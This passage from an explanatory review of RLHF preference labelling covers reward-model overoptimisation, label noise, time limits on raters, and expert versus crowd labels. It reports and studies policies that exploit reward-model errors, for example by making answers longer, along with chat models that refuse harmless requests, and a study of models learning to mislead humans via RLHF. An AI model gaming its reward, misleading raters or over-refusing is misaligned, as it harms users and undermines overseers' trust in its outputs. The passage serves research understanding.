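The fall in the last column is an example of overoptimisation, where a policy's learned score keeps rising after its true quality has started to drop. Early in training, the policy's answers resemble those the reward model learned from, so higher scores mostly mean better answers. Training favours answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones, so the score rises faster than quality. As the policy moves further from its starting point, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. The policy may keep making answers longer, for example, because longer ones were usually better in the training comparisons. Eventually most of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit the reward model's errors, and true quality falls.

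The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to maximise the smaller models' scores.

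They measured how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in the penalty formula from the first section, taken over the answers the policy writes. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward R was close to

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

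Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that rise. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the gain there. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

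Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons generally raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the gold reward reached at a given distance.

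Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes should help more. If a team splits the same distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances add up. This supports the Llama 2 team's practice of collecting new comparisons weekly.

One test prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, but the example also shows that the gold standard was itself a model that made errors.

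Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality.

### Overoptimisation with noisy labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's labels contained no random errors, unlike those of human raters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the best-of-n experiment with and without label noise. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In the noisy version, they sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The reward models then chose from up to 8,192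 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

The team also proves a limit on the gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve isn't far above the average. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 38%. The formula also implies that a team should let its policy move further as it collects more data, with K growing roughly as the logarithm of pM.

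In the experiments, the highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), with or without noise. The fit was slightly worse with noisy labels, and for the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well. This is further evidence that random errors slow progress without stopping it. The rule in the previous section suggests that when 20% of labels are flipped at random, 300,000 comparisons are as informative as 108,000 clean ones. If so, the theoretical limit falls by about 4% with p = 1 and 8% with p = 0.001.

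Real teams will probably lose more than this, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best number of answers to choose from. A team without a gold standard may stop too early or too late, and it can't reliably use the reward model's accuracy to decide when to stop. Wen and colleagues found that gold scores hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection when the gold standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the gold standard was a reward model trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold scores fell for nearly every imperfect copy, including copies of similar accuracy.

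One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that an answer needs a high score from more than one of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that cautious ways of combining the scores nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection with 25% label noise. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it, because reward models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. An ensemble therefore helps more with errors that vary between reward models than with errors that all of them learned from the raters.

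### Lambert and Calandra's alignment ceiling

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) argues that RLHF has a broader problem, because its stages have different objectives. The reward model learns to predict choices between answers, the policy learns to raise the reward model's score, and developers then judge the finished model by other standards, such as knowledge tests, mathematics problems and conversations with users. Progress at one stage often doesn't carry over to the next, though developers tend to assume it does. Lambert and Calandra connect this mismatch to chat models that refuse harmless requests on safety grounds or seem lazy. The idea comes from research on robots and other control systems, where a more accurate model of the world doesn't always lead to better decisions.

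Their ceiling limits what a given training process can gain, and it would remain even if raters never made a mistake. Razin and colleagues' squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, yet the policy trained on it improved slowly. Developers can raise this kind of ceiling without new labels by changing the reward model, the training algorithm or the evaluation. Raters set a different kind of limit. When most of them share a mistake, as in the first section's example of confident errors, the policy can learn to make it while all three stages are consistent with each other.

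## What does a time limit on each comparison cost?

Raters make more mistakes when they have less time for each comparison, but a team paying for a fixed number of hours then gets more comparisons. The extra labels can make up for the extra mistakes if the mistakes are random, but not if haste leads most raters to the same wrong answer. Direct evidence is limited because few researchers have given people different amounts of time to judge the same material.

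### From seconds to minutes

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took only a few seconds to compare two short video clips, but comparing text takes much longer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories on six qualities, and the median comparison took 5.2 minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters spent an average of 7.0 minutes choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query.

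Raters probably spent most of those seven minutes reading. When they also marked specific passages in both answers, the average time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. The researchers could then build an extra training pair from each passage a rater disliked, and so got 10.4 pairs per comparison instead of one. The extra pairs all come from one person's reading, so they repeat her mistakes and are worth less than nine more comparisons by other people. But marking the passages took only 36 more seconds, so a team may gain more by asking a careful reader further questions than by hurrying her.

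### Professional work takes hours to judge

The longest comparisons come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might call for a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by a human expert and by AI models.

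The experts took an average of 404 minutes to produce a piece of work, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to assess one, at a cost of $86. Assessing took about a quarter of the time and money that producing did. Wu and colleagues' raters compared summaries about three times as fast as they wrote them, so judging saves a similar share of the time for a short summary and for work that takes most of a day.

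These ratios are rough. The experts reported their own production times, which reviewers then checked, and the summary statistics for the same 220 tasks give a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five. Software logged the assessment times, but the average covers only each expert's first grading of a question, when she had to read the request and files. Later gradings were probably faster. The costs assume median wages, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that people this experienced would charge more.

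Judging can also take more time than it saves if most of the work is poor. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a professional would take on average if she asked a model to do a task, checked the result, and did the task herself whenever the result was worse than a human expert's. GPT-4o's work beat the expert's only 12.5% of the time, and using it this way would take about 15% longer than working alone. GPT-5's work won 39% of the time, and using it would be slightly faster than working alone.

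Even after long assessments, agreement between two experts averaged only 70.8%. Each expert's verdict counted as 1 if she preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a tie and a win counted as half agreement, as in *LIMA*. When further experts reassessed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better in about 23% of their ratings.

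Experts agree partly because the models often lose. If two experts each preferred a model's work at random 12.5% of the time and never marked ties, they would agree on 78% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's.

The time was not necessarily wasted, because the experts judged style, structure and formatting as well as correctness, and two competent lawyers may prefer different memos however long they read. High agreement also doesn't require long review. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged which of two captions better fitted its image, a task with very little reading, and any two of them agreed 95% of the time on average. Most of the comparisons were easy, with reference ratings about two points or more apart on a five-point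 scale. Such differences in difficulty can hide the effect of time, so measuring that effect requires keeping the material the same.

### The same questions with and without a limit

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, did this with reading comprehension. They hired writers to produce four-option questions about articles averaging roughly 5,000 tokens. Then 45 crowd workers who had passed a reading test answered the questions in timed and untimed versions. In the timed version, workers could study the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more to choose an answer after it disappeared. In the untimed version, workers read the whole article and answered all 20 questions about it.

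With the time limit, individuals were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Without it, they matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. If people either know the answer or guess, these figures correspond to about 65% and 94% accuracy on a choice between two options.

The untimed figure is slightly inflated because those people's own votes helped set the gold label. But when three new people answered each of 367 questions, their majority choice matched the gold label 93.5% of the time, so the label was probably sound.

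The gap between timed and untimed accuracy is likely larger here than it would be for ordinary comparisons. Pang and colleagues paid writers a bonus for questions that most people got wrong under the time limit and right without it, which encouraged questions that are hard to answer by skimming. The articles were far too long to read in 40 seconds, and blank answers counted as wrong.

Practice made people more accurate under the time limit. Their average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search an article. A team that tests a time limit on new raters may therefore overestimate how much it lowers accuracy.

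### What response times can add

The time a rater takes can itself be useful data, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options, and her running total drifts towards the one she prefers at an average rate v. She chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. If P is the probability that she chooses A, then

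P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time to decide = (a / v) × (2P − 1)

If v is the difference between the answers' scores and a is one half, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model of this kind to learn a reward from both choices and response times. Response times are most informative when nearly everyone picks the same answer, because the vote share then hardly changes as the gap in quality grows, but choices keep getting faster.

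Response times can also help when raters want different things. If one rater strongly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, their votes cancel, but the first will usually decide faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) accounts for such differences by giving each rater a separate drift rate. Collecting response times takes almost no extra effort. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments not designed to measure them often have time stamps.

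*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by response time and trains a reward model to put larger score gaps on the faster choices. It compares times only within groups, such as one rater's comparisons, because some people are slower than others. So far the method has worked better in simulations than with real raters. With simulated choices and times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well.

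Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons by 227 crowd workers, but response times did not help. They suspect this is because the recorded time also included rating how strong each preference was, judging several separate qualities and justifying the choices. Differences in reading time may also have obscured the signal. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide to the strength of a preference, and using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by three points, though collecting four labels per pair costs far more than recording response times.

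A strict time limit makes response times less useful, because it cuts off the slow choices that would reveal which pairs are close.

### Pace and fatigue

Response times could also reveal tired raters who start to rush. The story study plotted each person's times to check for this. Median times ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest person to 418 for the slowest. The fastest was an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady throughout, and leaving out this rater changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones. Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of carelessness. A single limit for everyone would also affect slow readers much more than fast ones.

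This is weak evidence about fatigue. At the median pace, 60 pairs take about five hours, while professional raters may do the work for months. The stories also had no gold labels, so a rater could have become less accurate at a steady pace without anyone being able to measure it. Agreement among the raters was low, and the researchers could not rule out noisy judgements as a partial cause.

### How much an hour of rating buys

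If errors are random, a team can estimate the best pace from the rule for noisy labels given earlier. When raters pick the better answer with probability q, each label is worth about (2q − 1)² labels without errors. If a comparison takes t minutes, then

information per minute ≈ (2q − 1)² / t

The table applies this to 100 hours of rating, with invented accuracies.

| Minutes per comparison | Accuracy | Comparisons in 100 hours | Equivalent number without errors | Information per minute |
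|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 3,000 | 270 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 76% | 1,200 | 324 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 80% | 600 | 216 | 0.036 |

Five minutes is the best choice here. Raising the limit from two minutes to five increases accuracy by 11 points, which more than makes up for having fewer labels, but raising it from five to ten adds only four points.

Spending k times as long on each comparison is worthwhile only if accuracy's margin over 50% grows by more than a factor of √k. If raters are 65% accurate at two minutes, they must be more than 73.7% accurate at five minutes to justify the extra time. At 73%, two-minute comparisons would still be better. A test on 200 pairs with gold labels has a standard error of about three points, so a team relying on a test that small could easily choose the wrong time limit.

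The drift-diffusion model helps explain why the best pace is often in the middle. A rater can decide faster by accepting less evidence, which means a smaller value of a. But she still has to read both answers before each decision, however quickly she then decides. Without that reading time, very quick choices would give the most information per minute, because many weak votes would together contain more evidence than a few careful ones. The next table shows a single pair with an invented drift rate of 0.5 per minute, where the random part of the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 after one minute.

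| Accuracy | Average minutes spent deciding | Information per minute, no reading | Information per minute, 3 minutes of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| 77% | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.067 |
| 88% | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0.096 |
| 95% | 5.4 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| 98% | 7.7 | 0.12 | 0.087 |

When reading takes three minutes, the best policy is to keep thinking until accuracy is a little above 90%. The longer the answers are, the less sense it makes to hurry the decision. The example assumes a fixed reading time, so it doesn't cover raters who skim to save time.

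The figures from *QuALITY* show how much reading time matters. Pang and colleagues estimate that the timed task took a little over a minute per question, including reading the question, and that the untimed task took about 2.75 minutes, because each person read an article once and answered 20 questions about it. After correction for guessing, the rule gives 0.08 for the timed answers and 0.28 for the untimed ones. If people had read an article for each question, at an assumed 240 words per minute, an untimed answer would have taken about 17 minutes and its value would have fallen to about 0.05, below the timed answers. This favours having a rater judge several answers to the same prompt in one sitting, as Ouyang and colleagues did, although one misreading of the prompt could then affect all of her choices.

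### When quick labels confirm a mistake

The rule fails when a quick look makes the wrong answer seem better. A polished report with a calculation error may win nearly every two-minute comparison but lose most ten-minute ones. The average accuracy at each time limit doesn't show how many pairs are like this.

On half of the final questions in *QuALITY*, at most two of the five timed people chose the right answer. This is weak evidence that haste misleads people in the same way, because chance could produce a similar result. If each person had an independent 48.2% chance of being right on every question, at most two of five would be right on 53% of questions. The wrong choices could also be spread over three options, and then the right answer would still get the most votes if enough people answered. Some questions probably drew most people to the same wrong option, since the writers had feedback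 on which wrong options were the most tempting.

Evidence from preference comparisons is even scarcer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used time limits of three minutes for one task and ten for another, but did not vary the limit within a task.

Suppose raters given two minutes per comparison are right 65% of the time on average, while raters given ten minutes are right 80% of the time on every pair. The two-minute raters' errors might be random, with 65% accuracy on every pair, or those raters might be right 75% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 25% of the time on the rest. In 30 minutes of rating time, a team can collect 15 two-minute votes or three ten-minute votes on a pair. In 150 minutes, it can collect 75 or 15. The table shows how often the majority choice would be right in this invented example.

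| Rating time per pair | Two-minute votes, random errors | Two-minute votes, shared errors | Ten-minute votes, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% | 79% | 90% |
| 150 minutes | Over 99% | 80% | Over 99% |

Two-minute and ten-minute comparisons give nearly the same result when errors are random. When errors are shared, collecting five times as many two-minute comparisons adds only one point. The rule assigns a higher value to two-minute comparisons in both cases because it uses only average accuracy.

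## Do experts give better comparisons than crowd workers?

Experts can probably catch errors in technical answers that crowd workers miss, but there is little direct evidence that training on expert comparisons gives a better model. Experts also often disagree with each other, although we can't judge their accuracy from that alone.

### Agreement among experts

The MultiPref dataset is unusual because two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair of answers. It contains 10,461 pairs, drawn from six models. Each rater marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie, which makes a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

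This isn't directly comparable with the agreement rates of 60% to 80% in earlier work, because raters could choose a tie. Jha doesn't define disagreement exactly, but says that a tie-breaking rule decides the experts' joint verdict on about half the pairs. That suggests Jha counts three outcomes (first answer, second answer or tie), so an expert who prefers the first answer disagrees with one who calls a tie. Two people choosing among three outcomes at random would disagree at most 67% of the time, which puts the experts' kappa at about 0.25 or less. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for all MultiPref raters, using a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The two measures differ, but they give no sign that experts agree with each other more than other raters do.

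One reason is that much of the disagreement has little to do with knowledge. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, while length played a part in 38% and 44%. Knowing more physics doesn't settle how long an explanation should be, and it can make a rater less typical of the people who will read the answer. In one MultiPref prompt, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asks what it means. A physicist may prefer the more technical explanation, but the simpler one would serve the user better.

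Experts can also disagree about technical questions. Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, asked ten chemists to score 148 key steps in plans for making complex molecules from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Some steps came from published syntheses and others from an AI system, and the chemists didn't know which were which. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but works with any number of raters. Alpha was 0.24 for strategic value, 0.23 for feasibility, 0.17 for overall quality and 0.13 for elegance.

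Elegance is partly a matter of taste, but whether a reaction would work is a factual question. Low agreement on feasibility therefore suggests that some of these chemists were wrong about some of the steps. However, some groups of chemists gave consistently higher scores than others. This lowers alpha but wouldn't change which of two steps a chemist preferred, so they might have agreed more if asked to compare steps.

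Specialists look far more consistent in other data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected about 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA from more than 6,400 people. They used general raters for everyday prompts, people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics, people with software engineering experience for code, and fluent speakers for prompts in other languages. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for the general prompts.

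These values are high largely because of filtering. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three judgements that agreed most. They also dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. For the earlier HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues give a filtered kappa of 0.878, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 when they kept all the raters' scores. The two figures are based on different kinds of label, but filtering probably explains most of the gap. After this much filtering, we can learn little from similar values for specialists and general raters about how often raters in either group originally disagreed.

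Better instructions can also raise agreement among experts. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, paid experts $250 an hour to judge AI answers to questions about images. In early trials, some raters objected to details that were unclear in the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team told raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions, the share of answers on which all three raters agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

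If each rater had the same independent chance of error on every answer, that change would have the same effect as raising individual accuracy from 85% to 91%. Under the rule for random errors, each label would then carry about 1.4 times as much information at the same pay.

### When the two groups choose different winners

Jha found 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs (about 265), and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

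It is tempting to conclude that the experts noticed something the crowd workers missed, but random errors could explain a result of this size. Suppose all four raters came from the same pool, ties were impossible, and each rater had a chance p of picking the more popular answer. Among pairs where both groups of two agreed internally, the share with opposite winners would be

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)²

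With p at 82%, any two raters agree about 70% of the time, which is an ordinary rate. The formula then gives about 9%, even though the groups don't differ. A researcher could test whether experts really prefer different answers by regrouping the same four raters so that each group has one expert and one crowd worker. If opposite winners are just as common after regrouping, expertise probably isn't the cause.

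Jha's results from a second dataset, MT-Bench, also suggest caution. They compare the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts, with no crowd workers. The two groups still picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 pairs where each group agreed internally.

When Jha ranked the six models in each dataset, both groups' labels produced the same order, but this is limited evidence that the choice of group doesn't affect rankings. In MultiPref, switching from one group to the other moved a model's win rate by up to 2.8 points, and most neighbouring models were at least 2.5 points apart. One pair was only 0.8 points apart and had an estimated 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance of a change rises to 86%.

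The stable ranking is even less reassuring for reward training, because a ranking uses only each model's average, while a reward model learns from individual pairs. Suppose that in every pair of answers from two models, one is longer and the other is more accurate, and each model writes the longer one half the time. If crowd workers always chose the longer answer and experts always chose the more accurate one, both groups would give each model a 50% win rate. Their rankings would match even though they disagreed on every pair. A reward model trained on the crowd workers' labels would teach a policy to write longer answers, while one trained on the experts' labels would teach it to be accurate.

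If the disagreements are random instead, a reward model can average them out much as a ranking does. So it matters whether the pairs that divide experts and crowd workers share a feature, such as a fluent answer with a technical mistake. Jha suggests that reward training would carry over the differences between the groups, but did not test this.

### Whether experts are right more often

To measure accuracy, researchers need gold labels, and most comparisons of open-ended answers don't have them. Simpler tasks show how much crowd workers can differ. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, used a dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers had judged whether comments on Wikipedia were personal attacks. The workers' accuracy ranged from 9% to 100%. Among 203 people who judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, it ranged from 20% to 98%. The most extreme scores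 may belong to people who labelled only a few items, but the spread suggests that the term "crowd worker" is a poor guide to how well someone judges. Careful selection within the crowd could improve labels considerably without hiring professionally qualified people.

Ghiasvand and colleagues estimate each worker's reliability while training a classifier, without seeing any gold labels. They assume that

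probability of a label = β × model's probability for that label + (1 − β) / K

where K is the number of options and β is the worker's reliability. A worker with a β of 1 follows the model's predictions, while a worker with a β of 0 guesses at random. On the three datasets with widely varying workers, this improved accuracy by an average of 2.9 points over the best competing method. The team had built its training sets from the most and least accurate workers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary crowd.

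*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar idea to preference training. On MultiPref, it scored most of the 227 raters as highly reliable and gave a small group much less weight. But it measures reliability by how well a rater's labels match the preferences the model has learned from everyone's labels. If one expert notices an error that most other raters miss, the method could treat her correct label as noise.

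Expertise should matter most when an answer looks right but contains a mistake that takes training to see. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts judge AI answers to mathematics problems and college-level questions in 30 subjects. All the answers reached the correct final result, but the experts rejected about 40% of them because the reasoning was flawed. The study didn't ask crowd workers to judge the same reasoning, so we don't know how many of the flaws they would have found.

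Experts can also tell only so much by reading. In a study by Armstrong and colleagues, chemists gave untested AI-designed steps about the same feasibility scores as steps from published syntheses, which had already worked in a laboratory. Only experiments could show whether the AI's steps are about as likely to work or the chemists couldn't see the difference on paper.

The evidence on accuracy is therefore limited. These studies show that crowd workers vary widely and that experts find many flaws in technical work. None of them scored experts and crowd workers on the same answers against an independent gold label, so they can't establish how much more accurate experts are.

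### Training on specialists' labels

A direct test of expert labels would be to train one reward model on experts' choices and another on crowd workers' choices about the same pairs, then compare the resulting policies. MultiPref has the labels for such a test, but datasets like it are scarce. Jha considered four datasets and could compare groups of raters in only two, because one of the others had a single rater for each conversation and the other had no record of who gave which label.

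Wang and colleagues come closer than most to answering this question, because they trained separate reward models on each part of HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of comparisons that mostly test whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one.

| Labels used for training | Pairs collected | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, all | JudgeBench, code |
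|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 18,638 | 77.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% |

The science and mathematics specialists' labels did about as well as the general raters' labels, despite covering roughly a quarter as many pairs. Each specialist label may have been more informative, but the prompts and answers were different too. Science questions may be better preparation for these tests than everyday requests.

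The software engineers' labels produced the lowest score on JudgeBench's coding problems. The gap behind the general raters' labels is small. The scores fit a test of 42 problems, so the difference would be two problems. Still, we might have expected the engineers' labels to score clearly higher.

Wang and colleagues think the instructions are part of the explanation. They asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked, while the tests check only whether the code works. The reward model trained on the engineers' labels scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted. On the hard comparisons, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, it scored 52.2%, barely better than chance. The engineers may have followed their instructions, and an expert's knowledge of what is correct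 helps little if the labels mostly reflect other qualities.

The team also trained two policies from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on the general, science and coding labels together. The other was an older model trained on HelpSteer2, which covered only general tasks. On the coding part of WildBench, where a language model scores answers to real users' requests, the starting model scored 51.7. Training with the older reward model raised the score to 57.6, and training with the new one raised it to 62.0. In the other four categories, the two trained policies scored within 1.4 points of each other.

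The advantage was concentrated in coding, as we would expect if the engineers' labels helped. But HelpSteer2 had left out coding prompts, so coding labels from general raters might have produced the same improvement. The new dataset was also more than four times as large as the old one, and the models that wrote the answers differed.

The reward model trained on labels from fluent speakers of other languages scored best on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it improved least. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, that policy rose from 62.4 to 69.8, while the policy trained with the combined English labels reached 87.0. A fair comparison of experts and crowd workers would therefore have to include the trained policies as well as the reward-model scores.

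### What an expert label is worth

Coyne notes that Anthropic's researchers justified their lightly supervised crowd partly by its expected return on investment. This choice is reasonable when crowd workers' errors are random, because a team can then calculate how many crowd labels would replace one expert label.

If an expert is right with probability q_E and a crowd worker with probability q_C, then

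value of one expert label in crowd labels = ((2q_E − 1) / (2q_C − 1))²

An expert who is right 85% of the time has a margin of 0.70, and a crowd worker who is right 70% of the time has a margin of 0.40. The expert's label is worth (0.70 / 0.40)², or about 3.1 crowd labels. Expert labels are therefore the better buy if each costs less than 3.1 times as much as a crowd label.

| Crowd workers' accuracy | Crowd labels worth one expert label, expert 85% accurate | Expert 95% accurate |
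|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49 | 81 |
| 60% | 12 | 20 |
| 65% | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.3 |

How many crowd workers an expert is worth depends heavily on how close the workers are to guessing. On everyday prompts, where they may be right 75% or 80% of the time, an expert is worth at most two or three of them. On technical prompts where they do little better than chance, an expert may be worth dozens.

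Suppose a crowd worker earns $20 an hour and takes as long as an expert over each comparison. At the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues paid, an 85% accurate expert is better value only if crowd workers are right less than about 60% of the time. At the roughly $47 an hour that GDPval's cost estimates imply for professionals, that threshold rises to about 73%. A team that guesses crowd workers' accuracy instead of measuring it on its own prompts could easily choose the wrong raters.

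The three-to-one exchange rate applies when a reward model pools labels across many pairs. Matching an expert on a single pair by majority vote takes more crowd workers. If each worker is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three workers, 84% with five and 87% with seven. Majority voting discards the margin, so a three-to-two result counts as much as a unanimous one. A team that wants reliable gold labels for a small test set may therefore have more reason to hire experts than a team collecting a large training set.

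These prices don't apply to pairs that most crowd workers get wrong, because no number of crowd workers can replace experts on those pairs, however cheap the labels are. Suppose crowd workers average 70% because they are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other fifth. On that harder fifth, the majority of three crowd workers is right 22% of the time, and the majority of fifteen only 5% of the time. If experts are right 85% of the time on the same pairs, the majority of five experts is right 97% of the time.

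Agreement rates can't identify the pairs that crowd workers usually get wrong, because two workers voting independently agree 58% of the time whether each has a 70% or a 30% chance of being right. Experts may share the crowd's mistakes or make their own, so their qualifications alone don't guarantee that more expert votes will help.

### When crowd workers ask a language model

A crowd worker can also give both answers to a chatbot and submit its choice as her own. Wang and colleagues let their raters search the web but banned language-model tools. Such a ban is hard to enforce when people work remotely, and a rater paid for each comparison can earn more by breaking it.

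The chatbot's choice may well be more accurate than the worker's own, but if many workers use the same model, their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose workers who judge for themselves have a 70% chance of being right on any pair, while the chatbot is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the other 20%. The table shows what happens if 40% of workers submit the chatbot's choice.

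| | No one uses the chatbot | 40% of workers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single label | 70% | 74% |
| Agreement between two workers | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 3 | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 15 | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy with unlimited votes | 100% | 80% |

The quality checks a team is most likely to run would all improve, because individual labels become more accurate and workers agree more often. Small panels also improve. But on pairs where the chatbot is wrong, only 42% of votes go to the better answer, so collecting more votes makes a wrong majority more likely. In this example, that happens once more than about 29% of workers use the chatbot.

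Real models are less consistent than this. Jha had three openly available models judge MultiPref pairs and found that they reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. If workers see the answers in different orders, some of the chatbot's mistakes will cancel out. But Wang and colleagues point to evidence that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. That bias would not cancel out, because it would affect every worker who used GPT-4.

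If experts use chatbots, a team could also lose some of what it pays them for. On pairs where each model's choice didn't depend on the order of the responses, Jha's three models agreed with the crowd workers' majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts' majority. The cause is unclear. The models may have learned from crowd workers' preferences, but this hasn't been tested. If experts secretly relied on such models, their labels would probably move towards the crowd's, and the team would be paying expert rates for judgements it could have bought directly from a model.

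## Which rater errors does more data not remove?

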